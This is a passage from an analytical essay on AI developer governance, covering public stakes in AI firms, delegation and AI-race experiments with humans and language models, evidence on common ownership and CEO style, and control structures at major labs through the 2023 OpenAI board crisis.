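Hart and Zingales suggested that a founder could resist drift through charter provisions, shares with extra votes or a board like a charitable foundation's. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter adds ways to make drift less rewarding. A company could give employees more shares if it meets safety goals over three years, though safety is hard to measure and some dangers may take longer than that to appear. It could also raise money through cheap debt that converts into shares if it abandons its mission, which would reduce existing owners' stakes.

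Such debt could protect a cautious leader. In the earlier race example, the owner gained 1 by replacing the leader once the rival had slowed down. If the dismissal triggered a conversion that reduced the owner's payoff by more than 1, the owner would keep the leader. Rivals could read the debt's terms in advance. The main doubt raised in the chapter is whether enough investors would buy the debt, since they would have to accept a lower return for the sake of the mission.

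### Doubts about public owners

A real government may care less about harm outside the firm than about winning elections, rewarding allies or beating foreign competitors, and it can use a stake in an AI developer to pursue any of these goals.

A financial stake alone could change how a government treats an AI developer. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 percent of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, which would give the US government a reason to help the company grow. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, warns that a state with such a stake may become less willing to investigate the company, make it liable for harm or challenge its market power. A government that both regulates a developer and profits from it could be less cautious than one that only regulates it.

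Owning shares in a company also doesn't make it pay for the damage it causes. A government could collect dividends from a developer for years without asking it to slow down. Fortune (2026) points out that policymakers would still have to agree on how to invest, manage the risk and spend the income.

National rivalry can also lead a state to choose much as an investor would. Suppose the government that owns lab 1 in the constructed example counts only the harm to its own citizens, which is 1 per unit of total speed rather than 5. Its payoff is −8 with a profit-maximising leader and −10.67 with a cautious leader after lab 2 has appointed someone who ignores the hazard. This government would rather keep the profit-maximiser, although people everywhere would be safer with the cautious leader. If lab 2 were in a hostile country, the government might also count lab 2's winnings as a loss.

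These motives can also affect who leads a company in which the US government owns no stake. In November 2026, the board of Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI developers use, reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after removing him. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) reports that the board allegedly acted under intense White House lobbying. President Trump argued that keeping Huang was essential to the US lead over China in AI. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that Trump personally held tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, though the White House denied a conflict of interest. A government that judges leaders by whether they keep the country ahead seems unlikely to seek one who would slow down.

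These doubts mean that a public owner's legal duties and independence matter as much as public ownership itself, but they do not make investors the better choice. A foundation or fund with a duty to prevent harm and no interest in elections would come closer to the public owner described in the models, though it could still depend on a government or investors for money.

### Proposals for public stakes in AI developers

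Public ownership of AI developers became a political issue in the United States in 2025 and 2026. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) reports that Altman first raised the idea of a government stake with Trump in 2025. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a fund that would give every citizen a share in the growth AI produces. By June, officials had held preliminary talks with developers about voluntarily giving the government equity, although Anthropic was reportedly not involved.

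The following month, Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Altman was suggesting each leading developer give the government a 5 percent stake, with the stated aim of sharing the gains. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raises other possible motives, including winning Trump's favour and securing government contracts. In favour of small stakes, Kalash says they may cost developers less than tough regulation or a forced break-up.

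The holder of a 5 percent stake with ordinary votes could not choose a leader against the wishes of the other owners. But influence also depends on the rights attached to a stake, as the government's holdings in other industries show. Thubron describes its stake of almost 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, acquired in 2025, as passive and without board seats. The government also received a "golden share" in US Steel that year, which according to CBS News lets it veto some of the company's decisions. A golden share that let the government veto the hiring or firing of the chief executive could protect a cautious leader while giving the state almost none of the profits.

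Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger transfer. His bill, introduced on 18 June 2026, would require AI companies with at least $200 million in annual receipts to hand over half their shares. *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a summary of the bill, describes a fund under seven commissioners. The president would nominate them from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders presented control as part of the purpose, saying in a statement from his office that the public must have "the ability to slow it down".

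The voting rules bring this proposal closer than the others to the public owner described in the theory. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), which is hostile to the bill, reports that the commission would get board representatives in proportion to its stake. These representatives would have to vote for worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this conflicts with the company's financial interests.

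In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) go further. They would turn the two companies into government agencies if they failed in the financial markets. Kalash instead wants small holdings in a separate fund, with votes capped or suspended so that politicians cannot use the holdings to control AI.

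| Proposal or precedent | Public stake | Voting power | Could the public choose a cautious leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2025 | Almost 10% | Passive, no board seats | No |
| US Steel, 2025 | Golden share | Veto over some decisions | It could block a choice only if the veto covered appointments |
| Voluntary stakes under discussion, 2026 | Not settled | Not settled | Depends on the terms |
| Altman's proposal, 2026 | 5% of each leading developer | At most a small minority, unless the shares carry special rights | Not without other owners |
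| Kalash, 2026 | Small, for example 1% to 5% | Capped or suspended | No, by design |
| Senator Sanders's bill, 2026 | 50% | All the votes attached to its shares, and board seats in proportion | It could block a choice, but would need at least one ally to make one |
| Schneier and Sanders, 2026 | 100% | Full control | Yes |

With half the votes, the commission could stop investors from appointing a reckless leader, but it could not appoint a cautious one if all the other owners opposed it. A deadlock would favour whoever already had the job, whether that leader was cautious or hasty.

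The commission would also feel pressure to protect revenue. The bill's supporters estimate that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and pay out 5 percent, or $350 billion, a year. If slower development halved the value of the shares, the annual payment would eventually fall by $175 billion, or roughly $500 per American. Reason magazine objects that a company voting against its own financial interests would ruin the fund. For safety, the greater danger may be that commissioners avoid such votes because the public has come to expect the money.

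The bill could help because one public body would own half of every large developer. In the constructed example, lab 2's investors partly offset lab 1's caution by appointing a leader who ignored the hazard. A commission with half the votes at both labs could block that appointment. Its duty to promote fair competition might prevent it from telling the labs to slow down together, but it could still judge each candidate by their attitude to public safety. The companies or their shareholders might also challenge the transfer of ownership as unconstitutional, as the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* notes.

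## Laboratory experiments on delegation and on AI races

The models assume that owners can predict how a rival will respond to a new leader, and that the rival responds in its own best interest. Experimenters have tested both assumptions by paying people to play owners and managers.

### Whether owners choose aggressive managers

Huck, Müller and Normann (2004) recruited 72 students in Berlin for *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*. Each student played the owner or the manager of one of two competing firms for 15 rounds. The market was essentially the earlier quantity example with every figure multiplied by five, so the price was 60 minus total output. In each round, each owner chose between a contract that rewarded profit alone and one that added a bonus of 12 per unit. Everyone saw both owners' choices before the managers picked their quantities.

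Theory predicts that both owners will pay the bonus, but they rarely did. The last two columns of the table show average output when only one of the two managers had a bonus.

| Version of the experiment | Owners' choices that included the bonus | Output of the manager without a bonus (theory: 16) | Output of the manager with a bonus (theory: 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rival throughout, four quantity decisions a year | 18% | 23.0 | 24.3 |
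| New rival each year, four quantity decisions | 16% | 21.5 | 23.9 |
| New rival each year, one quantity decision | 27% | 20.6 | 26.3 |

The bonus failed because the other firm's manager did not cut output in response. By the market formula, when the rival makes 24.3 units, a manager who makes 24 units instead of 20 lowers their own firm's profit by about 33 points and the rival's by about 97. Huck and colleagues suggest that people accept such losses because they dislike earning less than someone else.

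Owners were therefore right to avoid the bonus. In the version with a fixed rival, an owner who paid it alone earned 293 points on average. Two owners who both rewarded profit earned roughly 420 points each, estimated from their firms' average output. When rivals changed every year but managers made four decisions a year, no owner paid the bonus in the last five years.

An owner who appoints a hasty leader to frighten competitors could meet the same resistance. But the students could not choose a manager more restrained than a profit-maximiser, so the experiment provides little evidence about cautious leaders.

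Other owners did use aggressive incentives when they could tie pay to the rival's results. Barreda-Tarrazona, Georgantzís and colleagues let owners in a similar market reward either sales or performance relative to the rival, and owners chose relative performance more often. Managers responded to their contracts in the expected direction but tended to produce more than the model predicted. Owners weighted the two parts of the manager's objective more evenly than is optimal in theory.

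### When theory recommends a gentler manager

The case for an investor owner to appoint a cautious leader depends mainly on strategic complements, where rivals respond to restraint with restraint. Potters and Yang (2019) tested this directly in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes* by having 180 people in Tilburg play owners and managers, half with strategic complements and half with strategic substitutes.

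Each owner chose a weight between 0 and 2 for the firm's own profit in the manager's objective, and the rival's profit received a weight of 1 minus that number. If the owner chose 0.6, the rival's profit had a weight of 0.4. If the owner chose 1.4, it had a weight of -0.4, so the manager gained from reducing the rival's profit. Both managers knew the weights before they acted.

| | Weight predicted by theory | Average weight chosen | Choices above 1 |
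|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic complements | 0.6 | 1.19 | About 60% |
| Strategic substitutes | 1.4 | 1.38 | 74% |

Owners' choices were close to what theory predicts under strategic substitutes. Under strategic complements, theory predicts that owners will choose cooperative managers, but they more often chose competitive ones. The average weight was above 1 in all five sessions and did not move towards the prediction over time.

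The owners seem to have passed up a large joint gain. Under the experiment's payoff formula, each firm earns 44.4 if both managers care only about their own firm's profit, and 67.2 if both owners choose a weight of 0.6. If only one owner chooses 0.6, that owner earns 45.6 and the other earns 58.3, so most of the benefit goes to the rival, as in the earlier price example.

Potters and Yang think the managers' behaviour explains the owners' choices. In the market with strategic complements, managers cooperated more than their incentives gave them reason to. Owners therefore did not need to use incentives to encourage cooperation, and they could gain a little by making the incentives slightly competitive, because the other manager reacted less than the theory predicts.

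This result weakens the claim that profit-seeking owners will choose cautious leaders whenever rivals would follow. It doesn't rule out the claim, because AI developers' leaders may be less cooperative to begin with than the managers in Tilburg. The experiment also had no shared hazard, and such a hazard would give owners more to gain from a rival's restraint.

### Hiring someone to be ruthless

A delegate can also change how people judge a decision. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) studied the ultimatum game, the kind of bargaining in the earlier $6 example. Huck and colleagues report that proposers earned significantly more when they used a delegate, possibly because a responder who refuses an unfair offer also hurts the delegate, who may not deserve it. Potters and Yang note that responders could benefit from a delegate too.

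People can also be less generous when they delegate. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) found that people hired agents who shared less with a third party than they would have shared themselves. According to Potters and Yang's summary, people can have an agent act unfairly for them without feeling morally responsible. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) found that people who delegated an unfair decision could also shift the blame and escape punishment for it.

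An owner choosing between a careful and a ruthless leader may therefore be drawn to the ruthless one, whatever rivals do. An investor who would hesitate to order a release that testers consider dangerous could instead appoint a chief executive known for releasing products quickly, then truthfully say that the decision was the chief executive's. If regulators and the public mostly blame the chief executive, the investor also has less to fear from an accident.

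It's harder to avoid blame for dismissing a careful leader, because the owner or board has to do that itself. Publicity could therefore do more to protect a careful leader already in office than to encourage an owner to appoint one. However, the participants in these experiments were dividing money, so they lacked the selfish reason for caution that an owner has when also exposed to the hazard.

### People in a simulated AI race

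In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 340 participants recruited online completed a study in which they played companies in a technology race. In each round, two players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round from the fifth on. The player who was further ahead won 100 points.

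A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk was proportional to how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The loser kept the points earned along the way and faced no setback.

The experimenters preregistered the prediction that people would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent in the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which the experimenters added later. Players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

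Unsafe was tempting even at high risk. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, they split the prize and earn 59 points each. If one of them instead chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step. At a maximum risk of 60 percent, the chance of a setback is only about 7 percent, and the winner expects about 103 points while the other player gets 8.6.

The opponent's previous choice was the best predictor of a player's choice in the main regressions. In one of these, the odds that a player chose Unsafe more than doubled after the opponent chose Unsafe, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. The regression planned in advance, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, gave a weaker, borderline result (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent matching may therefore come from differences between pairs rather than from players reacting to each other.

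The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker than the study's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This association was barely significant in one full regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. The experimenters also warn that these associations do not show that one round's choice caused the next.

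The game's rules already reward this matching, so it is weaker evidence that rivals might slow down when one developer does. Against an opponent who always chooses Unsafe, a player does best by choosing Unsafe in most or all rounds. When the maximum risk is 60 or 90 percent, the best response to an opponent who is certain to choose Safe every time is to choose Unsafe once and Safe from then on. A leader known to be unconditionally cautious would therefore lead the rival to act much more safely but would lose the prize.

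The experiment cannot show whether real developers face similar incentives, because the experimenters chose the payoffs. It also left out the shared hazard, since one player's setback never harmed the other. Players therefore had no reason to slow down to make their rival safer.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-person race and compared them with the human participants. In the first five rounds, the models' averages ranged from well below to well above the human one:

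| Player | Share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Human participants | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average but did not respond to its opponent as people did. Pham and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each group to predict its choices from the state of the race. The opponent's last move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight for humans, 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, whereas people's choices varied widely at every level of risk.

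Pham and colleagues also gave models one of six descriptions of the company's executive, ranging from very cautious to very willing to take risks. In the models tested this way, moving from the most cautious description to the least cautious raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points. Changing the description resembles changing the leader, and it had a far larger effect than people's own attitudes to risk. But because the experimenters assigned the descriptions, the result shows only that models follow such instructions. It does not show that an owner would choose a cautious executive or that rivals would respond to one.

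In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when it was last. With the descriptions of players most willing to take risks, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because players who often choose Unsafe tend to get ahead, not because being ahead makes them reckless.

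It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, not one of the seven, that recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Language models are therefore a poor substitute for human players in experiments on how a developer would respond to a competitor's new leader.

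### From the laboratory to a company board

Laboratory experiments are a good way to test whether people reason as the theory assumes, because the experimenter knows the payoffs and can give everyone the same information. In these experiments, people often cared about how their earnings compared with others', cooperated without being paid to, or retaliated even when doing so reduced their own earnings. A forecast of how rivals will respond to a cautious leader therefore has to account for resentment and goodwill as well as profit.

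The small stakes make it hard to apply the results to companies. The prize in the AI race experiment was worth £2. People who will give up a few pence to punish a rival might not give up billions of dollars, although executives may care more than students do about pride and reputation. A player in the laboratory also decides alone, whereas a chief executive answers to a board and investors, who can insist on a faster pace.

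None of the AI race experiments had an owner who appointed a leader, so they do not test strategic delegation. The delegation experiments had owners but no catastrophe that could ruin both firms. In Huck and colleagues' experiment, each owner could change the manager's contract but could not replace the manager. A closer test would let owners appoint and dismiss a visibly cautious manager in a race where one firm's accident wipes out everyone's earnings.

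## Evidence from firms in other industries

Company records can show what boards do when billions of dollars are at stake, which laboratory experiments could not. But nobody assigns owners and managers to companies at random, so researchers have to separate the effect of an owner or manager from the effects of whatever led the company to have that owner or manager.

### Whether owners use pay to influence rivals

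The most direct test of strategic delegation uses a 2006 change in US disclosure rules, which required listed companies to publish more detail about how they paid their executives. Katz's argument about hidden contracts implies that owners had more strategic reason to reward executives for sales once rivals could see the reward.

Bloomfield (2021), in *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment*, found this pattern among companies with large market shares that compete mainly by choosing how much to produce. These companies added revenue-based pay to their chief executives' packages after the rule took effect. Over the same period, their spending on production rose and their profit margins fell, much as in the earlier quantity example when both owners pay a sales bonus. In his dissertation on the same rule, Bloomfield reported that smaller companies and those that compete on price did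 not make this change.

That contrast strengthens the result, because a general fashion for revenue-based pay would probably have spread to the other companies too. A small producer has little influence over its rivals, and a company that competes on price should want a manager who competes less aggressively. But every listed company came under the rule at the same time, and a financial crisis followed within two years, so something other than the rule may have caused part of the change in production and margins.

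Large companies therefore seem more willing to use aggressive incentives than the students in Berlin were. The evidence that owners deliberately reward restraint is weaker. *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation* (Aggarwal and Samwick, 1999) showed that the best contract for owners who want to soften competition pays a manager more when rivals do well. The more competitive the industry, the more weight the contract should put on rivals' results relative to the company's own. The paper also found evidence of this pattern in executives' pay.

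But executives' pay can rise with rivals' results simply because the same market conditions affect the whole industry. When the oil price goes up, every oil company earns more, and so do executives whose bonuses depend on profit. The same correlation could appear even if a board had never considered how competitors would react.

### When investors also own the competitors

When two companies compete for customers, an investor with shares in both gains on one but loses part of that gain on the other. Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2023), in *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives*, tested whether such shared ownership leaves chief executives with weaker incentives.

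They first calculated how much weight a company's owners would want it to put on a competitor's profit. Suppose an index fund holds 5 percent of both companies, a founder holds 10 percent of the first and none of the second, and the other shareholders are too small to count. If each owner's influence matches their shareholding, the weight for the first company is:

(5 × 5) / (5 × 5 + 10 × 10) = 0.2

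The first company's owners would then value a dollar of the competitor's profit as much as 20 cents of their own company's profit, a weight of 0.2. If the founder sold their stake to many small investors, the weight would rise to 1. Among US listed companies from 1992 to 2019, the median weight was about 0.26.

Antón and colleagues then measured how much a chief executive's wealth changes with the company's value, relative to annual pay. They compared each company with itself over time, allowing for industry trends and for the company's size, debt and volatility. Companies with more common ownership gave their chief executives weaker incentives:

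| Comparison | Fall in the chief executive's incentive |
|---|---|
| Common ownership rises from the 25th to the 75th percentile | 10.5% |
| The same rise, with other measures of common ownership | 6.6% to 11.1% |
| The same rise, with other measures of the incentive | 5.3% and 8.0% |
| A competitor joins the S&P 500 index, with different definitions of an industry | 10.1% to 16.4% |

At a large company, a chief executive with average pay and incentives would gain about $148 million if the company's value rose by half. If the incentive were 10.5 percent weaker, the gain would be about $15.5 million smaller.

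The last row of the table addresses the possibility that a company's plans affected both its ownership and its pay. When a competitor joins the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, index funds have to buy its shares. Shareholders of companies already in the index then own more of a rival, while those companies' own ownership stays the same. In the main version of the test, covering 163 such events, chief executives' incentives at those companies fell by 16.4 percent relative to companies in other industries. There was no gap beforehand, and it widened over the following years. Incentives did not fall significantly when the newcomer had moved up from a smaller index, which changed the funds' holdings much less.

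Antón and colleagues give the example of United Airlines, which joined the index in late 2015, when American Airlines was already a member. The next year, United changed its executives' contracts from focusing on market share and customer satisfaction to rewarding profit margins. A company can often raise its margins by selling less.

In the model, strong incentives make a chief executive work harder to cut costs, which lowers prices and hurts the owners' other companies. The owners can avoid this by not pressing for strong incentives, and the chief executive does not need to know who they are. This is different from appointing a restrained leader. At an AI developer, weak incentives could be a poor substitute for caution, since a chief executive with less reason to work hard might neglect safety as well as speed.

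Critics dispute whether common owners weaken incentives at all. Schneider, in *Executive Incentives Under Common Ownership*, studied awards that pay executives for outperforming other companies. The share of companies using them rose from under a third in 2010 to nearly two-thirds by 2021, while the three largest index-fund managers (BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street) were gaining influence. Companies were more likely to use such awards when these three managers held larger stakes in them, but the managers' stakes in competing companies made no significant difference.

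The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. A company can add a bonus for beating rivals while its chief executive's total wealth depends less on the company's value. But Schneider also found that companies with large holdings by the three managers tended to compare themselves with close competitors. Owners who wanted to soften competition would have little reason to support such comparisons.

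*Does Common Ownership Really Prompt Managers to Compete Less?* (2022) makes the broader objection that common ownership, at current levels, does not meaningfully change any of the main pressures on managers, from activist campaigns to pay. In *Strategies of Anticompetitive Common Ownership*, Hemphill and Kahan concluded that most of the proposed ways for common owners to reduce competition were implausible or lacked significant evidence. They also noted that existing research had not tested whether passive owners simply fail to encourage competition.

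Antón and colleagues supply part of that test by showing that pay incentives are weaker, but they did not measure whether managers then worked less hard or let costs rise. Other researchers have looked for effects on prices, including in a well-known study of airlines, but those results remain disputed. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2021) defended their airline study in *Research on the Competitive Consequences of Common Ownership*, arguing that critics often drew conclusions their evidence does not support.

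An AI developer's choice of speed is more like a decision about entry or investment than like the setting of air fares. Antón and colleagues cite research that found drug companies and airlines with common owners entered new markets less aggressively. They also note that common ownership could increase spending on innovation if discoveries help rivals, because an investor who owns both companies benefits when one learns from the other. Investors with stakes in several AI developers might therefore want more research, unless they take the shared hazard seriously.

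### Whether the person at the top changes the firm

Rivals have reason to respond to a leader's convictions only if those convictions affect what the company does. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) investigated this by following top managers who moved between companies. In a hypothetical example, a company that usually invests 10 percent of its assets a year invests 14 percent under one manager. The manager then moves to a company that usually invests 6 percent, and its investment rises to 10 percent. The same increase at both companies suggests that the manager caused it.

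Bertrand and Schoar found that individual managers account for a significant part of the differences in how companies invest, finance themselves and organise their work. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, used the same approach and found that managers also help explain companies' exposure to market-wide risks. Barker and Mueller (2002), cited in *Managerial Style*, studied research and development spending, the type of spending most comparable to an AI developer's speed. They found that chief executives' characteristics explained a significant proportion of the variation in this spending, even after allowing for differences between industries and companies.

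However, a board that has already decided to expand will look for a manager who likes to expand, and that manager's next employer may hire them for the same reason. Both companies would then invest more under this manager even if the manager had no influence over either company's plans.

Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, looked at chief executives who left for reasons outside the board's control, such as death or illness. Companies' policies did not change unusually after these departures. They did after other departures, and the changes were larger when the board had more candidates to choose from. This suggests that a leader's style matters mostly when a board selects the leader for it.

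That is encouraging for an owner who wants to make a developer more careful, because they would be choosing a style deliberately. It helps less if the owner wants to bind the company's future conduct. If the leader is carrying out the board's plan, rivals learn from the appointment what the board currently wants, but the board can later change the plan and the leader together.

A leader's personal values may still have some independent effect. *Shaped by Their Daughters* (Cronqvist and Yu, 2017) studied whether companies behave differently when the chief executive has a daughter, something boards are unlikely to consider when they hire. These companies were rated about 9 percent higher on social responsibility than the median company. The difference was largest for diversity but extended to the environment and the treatment of employees. Such policies usually cost a company far less than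 delaying its main product would, so the result is only weak evidence that a leader's values would survive a conflict with investors.

These studies of managers compare the policies of the companies that employed them. They do not measure whether competitors changed their behaviour because of who was hired, and an investor owner would be counting on that response.

### Owners with aims beyond profit

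Foundations control some large companies in northern Europe, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared foundation-owned companies in Denmark with others. The foundation-owned companies had more stable ownership, replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer.

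A cautious leader would benefit from an owner who rarely dismisses managers. But a founder is more likely to set up a foundation for a company that is already successful, so some of these companies might have lasted under any owner. Patient owners also do not necessarily favour restraint. A foundation that will wait twenty years for a new drug may still want its company to develop it before its competitors do.

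Evidence from nonprofit hospitals is a reason not to rely on legal form alone. Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, studied a change in California that made treating poor patients more profitable for hospitals. Private nonprofit hospitals responded to the incentive as strongly as for-profit hospitals did. The study covered only one kind of decision, and nonprofits may behave differently when patients cannot easily judge quality. Still, a board that receives no dividends can pursue money for its organisation as eagerly as an investor would, and an AI developer under nonprofit control could do so to pay for computing power.

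Private owners can have aims beyond profit too. *Competitive Behaviors and Non-Financial Objectives* (McCann and Vroom, 2013) examines closely held companies, which have only a few owners. It uses data on nearly 4,000 Texas hotels over eight and a half years, according to IESE, the business school where Vroom works. The closely held hotels appeared less focused on profit when entering or leaving a market and when setting prices.

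An owner's aims other than profit do not necessarily benefit the public. A family might keep a hotel open when an investor would close it, because the family enjoys running the business or wants jobs for its children. Competing hotels then face more competition. Similarly, a founder who controls an AI developer and wants above all to be part of the race might stay in it when an investor would leave.

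Comparisons between kinds of ownership can also mislead because owners choose the arrangement that suits each business. *Organizational Form and Performance* examined a large hotel company that ran some hotels itself and franchised others. The two groups performed quite differently, but the differences became small after the researchers allowed for other factors, and were no longer significant once they accounted for how the company decided which hotels to franchise. Studies of foundations and family owners face the same problem, usually with less information about why each owner chose the arrangement.

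Outside investors can quickly put a company's social aims under pressure, as happened at the online marketplace Etsy. Etsy went public in 2015 as a certified B Corporation, a status that the nonprofit B Lab gives to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. In 2017, after an activist investor criticised the company's spending, the board replaced the chief executive, Chad Dickerson, and the company cut jobs. Later that year, Etsy decided to give up its certification, which had not limited the board's power to replace Dickerson. One case cannot show how often this happens, and a company with no social aims might also have replaced its chief executive over poor financial results.

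### Capital and the shared hazard

AI developers need more outside money than most of these companies. A foundation-owned company with steady profits and little debt can often pay for its own growth, which lets it refuse investors' demands. But suppose a foundation holds 60 percent of an AI developer worth $100 billion, and the developer sells $50 billion of new shares to pay for data centres. The foundation's holding falls to 40 percent, and if every share has one vote, the other owners can now outvote it on the choice of leader. Special voting rights would prevent this, but investors could still refuse to provide the next $50 billion unless the developer went faster. The Danish evidence is therefore a better guide to a developer that can fund itself from revenue than to one that has to keep raising money.

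As in the earlier examples of diversified investors, the shared hazard gives anyone with stakes in several developers a further reason to want a slower race. The weight on competitors' profits roughly indicates the size of this effect. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy the full value of three equally valuable developers. Owners who care only about their own developer count a third of the total loss. Owners who give each competitor's profit the median weight of 0.26 count 1 + 2 × 0.26 = 1.52 of the three losses, or about half. They also gain less from winning, since taking a prize worth 100 from a competitor is worth only 74 to them.

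Owners with stakes in several AI developers would want a slower pace than owners with a stake in only one, but they might not act to bring it about. In Antón and colleagues' model, common owners can weaken a chief executive's incentives by doing nothing. To put a cautious leader in charge of an AI developer, owners would have to agree on a candidate, appoint that person and keep them in office.

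## Who appoints and dismisses the leaders of AI developers

Outside investors cannot outvote the other owners at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI, because a foundation, a trust or the founders hold the decisive stake in each company. An investor who wanted to replace a cautious chief executive at one of them would need to use something other than a shareholder vote, such as withholding money or computing power.

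| Developer and date | Who elects the board | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Leader's own stake | Directors' legal duty | Who can change the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | The OpenAI Foundation | The board | Sam Altman: none | Balance profit with a public benefit, but consider only the mission on safety and security | The board must propose any charter change, after notice to Delaware's attorney general |
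| Anthropic, November 2026 | A trust elects four of seven directors, and the founders normally decide the rest | The board | Dario Amodei: about 245 million shares, worth $20 billion at the offer price | Balance profit with a public benefit | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
| Google (Alphabet), 2025 | Shareholders, with Larry Page and Sergey Brin holding just over half the votes | The board | Sundar Pichai: well under 1% | Ordinary duty to the company and its shareholders | A majority of votes, which Page and Brin hold |
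| Meta, 2025 | Shareholders, with Mark Zuckerberg holding about 60% of the votes | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | Zuckerberg: about 13% | Ordinary duty | A majority of votes, which Zuckerberg holds |
| xAI (SpaceX), June 2026 | Shareholders, with Elon Musk holding most of the votes | The board, which Musk can replace | Musk: the largest holding | Ordinary duty | A majority of votes, which Musk holds |

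### Founders with most of the votes

At Google, Meta and xAI, one or two founders hold shares with extra votes, so they control the company while owning much less than half of it. Page and Brin, who no longer run Google, could appoint and keep a cautious chief executive, or insist on faster AI development, even if every other shareholder objected.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind and has often warned about the risks of AI, has less job security than Alphabet's chief executive. He works for a subsidiary, so Alphabet's management could replace him without asking shareholders. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

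Zuckerberg and Musk are both owner and leader, so neither has delegated anything. Rivals may respond to what they believe about either man's character, but no board could hold him to a promise to go slowly. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI makes move to go public one week after rival Anthropic* reports that Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, had absorbed xAI by the time SpaceX prepared to list its shares in June 2026. xAI had started in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside profit, but it had dropped that status by May 2024. Such a legal duty gives rivals little assurance if the person who controls the company can remove it.

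### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss their chief executive without asking any investor. The company began as a nonprofit and later created for-profit subsidiaries to raise money, but the nonprofit's board still oversaw them all. Investors including Microsoft had agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times what they put in, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains, and OpenAI advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

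On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them, but gave no example and did not mention a dispute about safety. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chair of the board, and he resigned from the company the same day.

Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. By Monday it had offered to hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory, with jobs for any colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, signed it too, though he had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

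Late on Tuesday, the directors agreed to bring Altman back. Adam D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers took the third seat. Microsoft later received a non-voting observer seat.

One explanation is that staff and investors held the decisive power all along, regardless of the charter. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, the directors would have kept control of an almost empty company while the same people continued the same work where OpenAI's charter did not apply. Employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt an upcoming sale of some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

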